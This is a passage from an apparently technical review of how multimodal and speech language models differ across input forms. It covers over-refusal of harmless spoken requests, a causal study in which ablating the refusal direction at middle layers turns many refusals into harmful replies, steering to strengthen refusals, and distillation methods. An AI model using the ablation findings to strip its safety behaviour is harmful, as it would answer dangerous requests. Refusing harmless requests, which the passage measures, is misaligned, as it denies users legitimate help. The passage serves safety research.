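| Qwen2-Audio | 83.4 | 17.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.6 | 66.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 68.8 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.6 | 43.8 |
| GPT-Audio | 41.6 | 42.8 |

GPT-Audio refused at nearly the same rate with and without the background, so on average it did not use the context. Qwen2-Audio's rate fell by about 66 points. It may have recognised the scenes, but the added sound may also have made the words harder to hear or drawn attention away from them. Playing the same requests over an unrelated sound would separate these explanations.

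All 12 models refused less often when they also received a written description of the background. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that the models fail to interpret the sound or to use it in their safety judgment. The comparison favours the written descriptions, though, because text-based models had used the same kind of description to approve each pair of request and scene. But people who listened to a sample of the recordings judged 95.3% of them harmless in context, so the sounds usually gave enough information.

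Telling GPT-Audio to analyse the background before replying lowered its over-refusal rate from 43.0% to 18.0%. Yang and colleagues report similar drops for two other models but give no matching figures for harmful requests, so the prompt may have improved the models' judgment or just made them refuse less.

### Where does a spoken refusal come from?

Speech models are usually built by adding audio parts to a text model that already refuses harmful requests. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) tested whether refusals of spoken requests depend on the added audio parts or the original text model.

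They used 588 harmful requests, each paired with a benign one about the same subject, and turned all of them into synthetic speech. At several points in a model, they computed the refusal direction from the spoken requests, removed it at one point at a time, and measured the effect on the first token of the reply. Refusals tend to begin with words such as "I'm" or "Sorry", and compliant replies with words such as "Sure" or "Here". The refusal margin compares the total probability of the two groups:

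$$G = \ln \frac{P(\text{refusal opener})}{P(\text{compliance opener})}.$$

The table shows how removing the direction changed Qwen2.5-Omni's margin on harmful requests. A positive margin favours refusal. The requests come from four categories that Foo and Lee had not used to compute the direction.

| Where they removed the direction | Change in margin |
|---|---|
| Audio projector | −0.013 |
| Language model, layer 8 | −0.10 |
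| Language model, layer 14 | −2.51 |
| Language model, layer 16 | −7.10 |
| Language model, layer 17 | −9.19 |
| Language model, layer 20 | −5.43 |

Removing the direction at layer 16 lowered the average margin from 6.85 to −0.25, so the odds of a refusal opener fell from about 940 to 1 to slightly below even. Removing the corresponding direction at the projector, where the audio vectors enter the language model, changed these odds by only about 1%. Removing 16 directions there changed the margin by 0.14.

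Removing these directions had large effects on the margin only in the middle and later layers of the language model. If the audio parts had added their own signal to refuse along one of these directions, removing it at the projector should also have lowered the margin substantially. In the other four models that Foo and Lee examined, removal also had its largest effect inside the language model.

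Foo and Lee also tested a direction computed from typed requests. Removing it while Qwen2.5-Omni processed speech had 99% of the effect of removing the direction computed from speech, which suggests that spoken and typed refusals rely on much the same signal in layer 16. But when the model read typed requests, removing the speech direction had only 73% of the effect of removing the text direction.

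#### What the projector result leaves open

The audio still matters, since the margin fell by 4.7 when Foo and Lee replaced the audio encoder's output with zeros. The language model can't recognise a harmful request until the encoder supplies the words, and the encoder may supply them in a way that no small set of directions captures.

A projector vector also covers only a short stretch of sound. Whether a request is harmful often depends on how its words combine, which the language model works out in later layers. Removing one direction from typed word vectors at the same early point might have just as little effect. Without that comparison, the small effect at the projector isn't strong evidence about whether speech and text differ in how the signal first arises.

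The size of the effect at layer 16 also depends on how the benign requests are worded. Foo and Lee wrote them from templates, while the harmful requests had more natural wording, so the direction may partly have captured this difference in style. With naturally worded benign requests, the effect shrank from 7.10 to 1.79, which is still much larger than the 0.03 at layer 8. The evidence is therefore stronger for where the effect occurs than for how large it is.

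#### Why the written reply may stay the same

Removing the direction lowered the margin by similar amounts in four models but had very different effects on their full replies. The last column gives the share of refusals that turned into harmful replies.

| Model | Original margin | Change in margin | Refusals turned harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 6.85 | −7.10 | 75% |
| Voxtral | 4.08 | −5.56 | 49% |
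| Ultravox | 13.12 | −7.69 | 10% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 8.18 | −6.03 | 0% |

Ultravox's margin started so high that a drop of 7.69 would still leave it at about 5.4, strongly in favour of refusal. By the same calculation, DeSTA2.5's margin would be about 2.2, and those of Qwen2.5-Omni and Voxtral would fall below zero. This is only a rough explanation, because the original margins and the changes come from separate runs.

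The margin also covers only the first token. A model can begin with a compliant word and still decline in the next sentence, or begin with "I'm" and then help. After the direction was removed from Qwen2.5-Omni, the sign of the margin matched the judged outcome of the full reply for only 70% of the harmful requests. Researchers who find a lower margin for speech than for text would therefore need to check the full replies before concluding that the model is less safe for speech.

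### Strengthening refusals of spoken requests

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARSteer*, also used the inherited text model, but to make the model more likely to refuse spoken requests. They compared the model's vectors for harmful spoken requests with and without an added written sentence, "I cannot assist with that." The average difference gave a direction towards refusal. They then removed the parts of this direction that overlapped with the main ways the vectors for harmless spoken requests vary, and added the rest to the model's vectors as it replied.

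On a spoken version of FigStep, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer fell from 51.6% to 10.8% for Qwen2-Audio and from 15.6% to 10.0% for Kimi-Audio. Lin and colleagues tested over-refusal with harmless requests that used similar words, such as how to obtain an official bank statement instead of how to fake one. They report these results as a balanced refusal rate:

$$\text{BRR} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[R_{\text{harmful}} + (1-R_{\text{harmless}})\right],$$

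where each $R$ is the share of requests refused. It rose from 70.2% to 79.95% for Qwen2-Audio and from 61.4% to 88.8% for Kimi-Audio.

A higher balanced rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer unnecessary refusals, because it can come entirely from refusing more harmful requests. Qwen2-Audio refused 21.6% of the harmless requests before the change. Its new score is consistent with any rate up to about 40%, so it may now refuse more of them. Kimi-Audio's score means it refused at most about 22%. By comparison, a written safety instruction reduced Qwen2-Audio's harmful answers to a similar level, 12.0%, but made it refuse 63.6% of the harmless requests.

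Lin and colleagues computed their steering directions from text because directions computed from recordings had increased harmful answers. They conclude that speech vectors are unsuitable for steering. However, one of their two speech directions pointed from harmful requests towards safe ones, so adding it would likely weaken refusal in text as well. The other pointed from compliance towards refusal, so its failure is better evidence for their conclusion. Foo and Lee computed a refusal direction from speech that strongly affected the margin in Qwen2.5-Omni, which is evidence against a general claim that speech vectors contain no usable refusal direction.

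## What brings the answers closer together?

Training can remove most of the accuracy gap between text and another form, at least on tasks like those in the training data. The main methods use a model's behaviour on text to guide how it should handle images or speech. Transcribing the input before answering takes fewer resources than training, but it helps some models and makes others much worse.

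A remedy can make a model more accurate on the form it handles less well without making its answers to the same content agree more often across forms, so accuracy and agreement need separate checks.

### Teaching a model from its own text solutions

Distillation trains a student model to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model. Sun and colleagues use the same model in both roles, which they call self-distillation. They had found that models often skip their working when a problem is an image, so they trained on full solutions:

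1. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B the typed training problems from GSM8K and saved its step-by-step solutions.
2. They discarded the solutions with wrong final answers.
3. They drew each remaining problem as an image and paired it with the saved solution.
4. They trained the model to produce that solution from the image. They also included typed problems, so that the model wouldn't get worse at text.

Sun and colleagues trained with LoRA, adding its extra parameters to the language model, the image encoder or both. Accuracy on pictured problems rose from 30.7% to 92.7% with the language model alone, 85.3% with the encoder alone and 92.6% with both. They conclude that adapting the language model matters most. But training only the encoder also recovered 55 of the 63 missing points, so improving accuracy by training one part doesn't prove that the problem was in that part. The encoder also has only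 about 0.4 billion parameters, compared with the language model's 8 billion, which leaves less room for changes.

The table shows accuracy in percent before and after training the language model. All the training problems came from GSM8K, so the other three tests measure transfer.

| Test | Text | Image | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 93.6 → 94.1 | 30.7 → 92.7 | 62.9 → 1.4 |
| ARC (science) | 91.7 → 91.5 | 91.0 → 91.9 | 0.7 → −0.4 |
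| MMLU (knowledge) | 78.4 → 75.5 | 71.0 → 72.7 | 7.4 → 2.8 |
| HumanEval (code) | 76.2 → 84.1 | 82.9 → 82.3 | −6.7 → 1.8 |

The model's accuracy on typed MMLU questions fell by 3 points, which contradicts Sun and colleagues' claim that it preserved its abilities on the other tests. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance in which questions were chosen. It accounts for almost two thirds of the narrowing of the gap on MMLU. On HumanEval, the model solved 13 more typed problems and one fewer pictured problem, but the test has only 164 problems and scores on it vary a lot.

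Sun and colleagues report success on two open architectures, but they ran each training set-up only once, so differences of a point or so between set-ups could be due to chance.

The large gain on GSM8K fits the idea that the model now works through pictured problems, since it learned from full solutions. Accuracy alone can't confirm this, but longer replies to images after training would be direct evidence. A prompt might achieve much of the same gain. When Lau and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B to show its working, it lost only 4.7 points on pictured maths problems from another test, without any extra training. Trying the same prompt on the pictured GSM8K problems would show how much self-distillation adds.

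### Training on sentences that contain pictures

Self-distillation helped with pictures of text that the model could already read. For pictures of things, Hua and colleagues built training data the same way they built their TokenSwap benchmark. They took Magpie-Pro, a collection of typed requests and model-written answers, and replaced some words in the requests with generated pictures, leaving the answers unchanged. If a picture of a rabbit replaces the word "rabbit" in a request for a story, the model still has to learn to write the same story.

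The data contained 116,722 requests with an average of 1.75 pictures each. To produce so many, Hua and colleagues used only one of the benchmark's three filters, which checked that each picture fitted its sentence.

They tested the data at two stages in the training of Qwen2-VL-7B. Before instruction tuning, the stage in which a model learns to follow requests, they trained the model on the requests without the answers. During instruction tuning, they mixed the full examples into a standard set of visual instructions. In each case, a control model received the same examples entirely as text.

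When they added the data during instruction tuning, the gap on TokenSwap-Bench was:

- 23.2 points with the standard instructions only;
- 26.8 points with the extra examples as text;
- 16.7 points with the extra examples containing pictures.

The pictures therefore reduced the gap by 10.1 points compared with the same examples as text, but by 6.5 points compared with adding no examples. The 10.1-point figure isolates the effect of the pictures, but the other is more useful to a developer deciding whether to add the data. Hua and colleagues found similar reductions when they used the data before instruction tuning.

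Familiarity with the style of the benchmark's pictures can't fully explain why the gap shrank. The training pictures came from the same process as the benchmark's, but training on existing photographs and other retrieved images reduced the gap by a similar amount.

An experiment with InternVL3-8B that used 12% of the data supports the result. The method raised accuracy on questions with pictures from 43.8% to 51.8%, while accuracy on typed questions barely changed (74.1% to 74.8%), so the gap narrowed from 30.3 to 23 points. Adding the same examples as text instead widened the gap slightly, to 32.4 points.

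Qwen2-VL-7B's scores on ordinary image tasks hardly changed. It scored 63.8% on GQA, a set of questions about photographs, with the standard instructions and between 63.5% and 63.9% with TokenSwap data. On TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in photographs, all four versions trained on TokenSwap data scored 0.2 to 0.8 points lower.

The method also transfers unevenly to other kinds of image. Hua and colleagues made a second training set in which photographs of words replaced typed words, such as a picture of "RESCUE" in "They planned a quick rescue mission at dawn". Training on this set raised accuracy at reading photographed words from 90.0% to 92.7%, but accuracy on TokenSwap-Bench's pictures of things fell slightly, from 44.7% to 43.9%. Training on pictures of things also raised word-reading accuracy, to 92.0%, which conflicts with the paper's statement that training helps only when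 the training and test images are of the same kind.

### Matching the output for speech to the output for text

The text model underlying a speech model can serve as its teacher. Both models receive the same question, the teacher as text and the speech model as audio, and each assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the speech model to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

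Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. If $P(a)$ is the teacher's probability for option $a$ and $Q(a)$ the student's,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_a P(a)\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

Suppose that the only options are "yes" and "no". The teacher gives "yes" 90% after reading the question, and the student gives it 60% after hearing it. The divergence is

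$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.4} \approx 0.365 - 0.139 = 0.226.$$

It would be zero only if the two models' probabilities were identical. It also depends on the order of the models, and swapping them gives 0.311. The student learns more from the teacher's probabilities than from its chosen answer alone, because the probabilities also show how strongly the teacher prefers that answer.

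A low divergence doesn't guarantee the same answer. In the example, both models give "yes" the higher probability despite a divergence of 0.226. If the teacher gave "yes" a probability of 51% and the student gave it 49%, the divergence would be only 0.0008, but their answers would differ. Training can therefore make the probabilities much more similar on average and still leave the models with different answers in many cases where two options are nearly tied.

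SALAD (Cuervo et al., 2025) trains speech models with KL divergence. Its second training stage lowered the average gap between speech and text from 9.0 to 4.8 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 9.0 to 7.1 points for a 7-billion-parameter model.

#### Learning from the student's own replies

A student can also learn from replies written by the teacher. But in use it has to continue its own replies, and an early mistake may lead it into a situation that the teacher's replies never covered. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the replies during training and using the teacher's probabilities to guide it at each step of those replies.

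*X-OPD* (2026) uses on-policy distillation from text to audio to train Qwen3-Omni, with a text-only Qwen3 model as the teacher. It updates the whole language model but leaves the audio encoder and the adapter that connects them unchanged. The setting $\lambda$ controls the mix of typed and spoken training, from 0 (only spoken) to 1 (only typed), with a default of 0.5. CORD (2026) uses the same kind of distillation.

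Sun and colleagues also call their image method on-policy, but their model wrote its solutions from typed problems before training began. It wasn't trained to correct replies that it had started from an image.

### Giving the language model words instead of sound

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side*, argue that a speech model should receive something closer to ordinary text. Their system, TextPro-SLM, works in three steps:

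1. An adapted version of Whisper transcribes the speech and produces a vector for each token of the transcript. During its training, another network had to reconstruct the sound from the words and these vectors, so the vectors had to preserve information about the voice.
2. The system averages the vectors into one and places it before the transcript.
3. The language model reads this vector and the transcript, which together look almost like a typed prompt.

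To train the language model, Cui and colleagues turned typed requests into synthetic speech and transcribed them with the adapted Whisper. The original text model answered each transcript, and the new model learned to give the same answer. They also trained the new model to identify a speaker's emotion, gender, accent and age.

The table compares TextPro-SLM with SALAD, other speech models and systems that pass a Whisper transcript to a text model. Cui and colleagues' published averages include a sixth test that has no SALAD result, so the averages here cover only the five tests with results for every system. A system's gap is the original text model's accuracy on typed questions minus the system's accuracy on speech. The last column averages the absolute values of the gaps, so positive and negative gaps don't cancel.

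| System | Accuracy on speech (%) | Average gap (points) | Average size of gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper + Qwen2.5-3B | 70.5 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| SALAD-3B | 72.6 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| TextPro-SLM-3B | 70.6 | 2.8 | 4.7 |
| Whisper + Qwen2.5-7B | 76.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| SALAD-7B | 75.7 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Kimi-Audio-7B | 76.6 | 4.0 | 9.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 77.1 | 3.5 | 5.4 |
| TextPro-SLM-7B | 79.9 | 0.7 | 1.5 |

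The larger TextPro-SLM has the highest accuracy and the smallest gap by either measure. The smaller one, TextPro-SLM-3B, does no better than an ordinary transcript and is less accurate than SALAD-3B. Most of SALAD-3B's advantage comes from PIQA, a test of physical common sense, where it scored 78.1% and TextPro-SLM-3B scored 56.9%. Guessing would score about 50%. The two systems started from different versions of Qwen2.5, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

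Average gaps can be misleading because differences in opposite directions partly cancel. Kimi-Audio, for example, scored 22.6 points below its text model on one test and 14.8 points above it on another. The gaps also compare two different models, so they don't show whether TextPro-SLM itself would answer a typed question the same way as a spoken one.

Most of TextPro-SLM's performance comes from having a transcript. Given the adapted Whisper's transcripts, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 79.7% across all six tests without further training, compared with 82.5% for the complete system. Part of that 2.8-point gain may come from practice with the format, since the training included spoken multiple-choice questions. Training on voice characteristics alone, without the text model's answers, lowered the average to 69.9%. Training on those answers therefore also protects knowledge that the model would otherwise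 lose.

On spoken maths problems, the gap was 5.0 points for TextPro-SLM-7B, 19.7 for Qwen2.5-Omni and 29.2 for Kimi-Audio. TextPro-SLM's gap grew with difficulty, from 0.7 points on elementary problems to 10.9 on college ones. Cui and colleagues didn't include a plain transcript in this comparison, so the transcript alone may explain much of TextPro-SLM's advantage. *X-OPD* and CORD aren't in any of these comparisons, so there is no common test for ranking them against SALAD or TextPro-SLM.

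### Do individual answers agree more often?

Sun et al., Hua et al. and Cui et al. report accuracy and the gaps between formats, but not how often individual answers match. In one case, the published scores are enough to show that agreement rose.

After self-distillation, Qwen3-VL-8B's text and image answers to GSM8K problems agreed more often, by at least about 50 percentage points. Before training, it failed 6.4% of the problems as text and solved only 30.7% as images. At most 37.2% of its answers could have matched, even if every problem it failed as text had led to the same wrong answer as an image. After training, it solved 94.1% as text and 92.7% as images. Each problem has one correct number, so at least 86.8% of its answers matched, even if it never failed the same problem in both forms.

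The other results compare overall scores, which don't show whether the models get the same questions right. TextPro-SLM-7B scored 89.4% on spoken ARC-Challenge questions, and its text model scored 89.2% on typed ones. If the two models failed on different questions, one could be right and the other wrong on up to 21% of the test. The researchers could check this by comparing the answers they have already collected.

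### What a text teacher gets wrong

Using text as the teacher assumes that the model's text answers are better. In the earlier example, a model solved 85 of 100 questions as text and 75 as images, including five that it solved only as images. If it learned to copy its text answers perfectly when shown images, agreement would rise from 74% to 100% and image accuracy from 75% to 85%, but five right answers would become wrong. Where images work better, as they did for more than half of the models on *SEAM*'s chess questions, copying the text answers would lower accuracy overall.

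KL divergence has the same limitation. If the correct answer in the two-option example is "no", a student that matches the teacher perfectly will lower its probability for the correct answer from 40% to 10%. With TextPro-SLM, a transcription error can also cause the teacher to answer the wrong question, and the student is then trained on that answer.

Discarding wrong solutions before training helps, but it requires an answer key. When Sun and colleagues trained both parts of Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy on GSM8K problems shown as images was 92.6% with wrong solutions discarded and 91.3% with them kept. The difference was small because the model solves most of these problems as text. It answered only 43.8% of the graduate-level questions in GPQA correctly as text, so training on its unfiltered solutions to such questions would mostly teach it wrong answers.

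Accuracy can also fall as the gap narrows. On MMLU, self-distillation reduced the gap from 7.4 to 2.8 points, but the average of the text and image scores fell from 74.7% to 74.1%. The conflict between agreement and accuracy was much larger in Khanbayov and Kurban's experiments with charts, where agreement rose and accuracy fell in every training run. Agreement is therefore a useful aim only alongside accuracy in both forms. Training can also affect refusals, which none of these accuracy tests measure.

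### Transcribing in a separate pass

Users who can't retrain a model can have it transcribe an image, then submit the transcript as a new typed question. This recovered all the points Qwen3-VL-8B had lost on GSM8K but lowered GPT-5.2's score by 28 points, so it doesn't work reliably across models.

Transcription also lowered ARC scores for five of the seven models that Sun and colleagues tested. Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 91.0% to 71.5%, and the other four lost between 20 and 23 points. Such similar losses across different models point more to a common fault in the procedure, perhaps in how the transcripts presented the answer options, than to separate reading errors. Qwen2.5-VL-32B gained 4 points. The only way to know whether transcription will help a particular model with a particular kind of question is to test it.

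Layout is easy to lose in a transcript. Lost indentation probably explains why three models solved none of the HumanEval programming problems from their transcripts, although they were prompted to preserve line breaks and spacing where possible. Descriptions of diagrams and photographs lose even more, because they include only the details the model wrote down.

A second pass also takes more time and computation, because the model has to process the image, write out all its text and then read that text before it answers. Sun and colleagues left this mode out of their tests on full scientific papers because it would have cost too much.

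People who draw text as images themselves can also try a smaller font. In Sun and colleagues' tests on ARC and HumanEval, compact 10-point text on a full-size canvas led to higher accuracy than larger text. This requires nothing extra, but sending the original text would avoid the problem altogether.

A separate speech recogniser is a strong, simple choice when only the words matter. The Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B combination came within half a point of Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy in the five-test comparison. But its language model gets no information about how the person spoke, so it can't tell a sincere "great" from a sarcastic one unless the other words make the difference clear.

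TextPro-SLM keeps some information about the speaker's voice. Its 7-billion-parameter version averaged 64.8% at identifying emotion, gender, age and accent, compared with 58.7% for Qwen2.5-Omni. The accent test used recordings from Common Voice, which also supplied the training data for age, so familiarity with similar recordings may have raised the accent score. The model represents the voice in a single averaged vector, which can't show where in a sentence the tone changed. Adding a vector for every five tokens of the transcript raised the average score only to 65.8%.

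TextPro-SLM also shares some limitations with ordinary transcription. It has to wait until the user has finished speaking, accepts at most 30 seconds of audio and doesn't handle sounds other than speech. A system that depends on words could miss a barking dog or a smoke alarm, because neither has a transcript.
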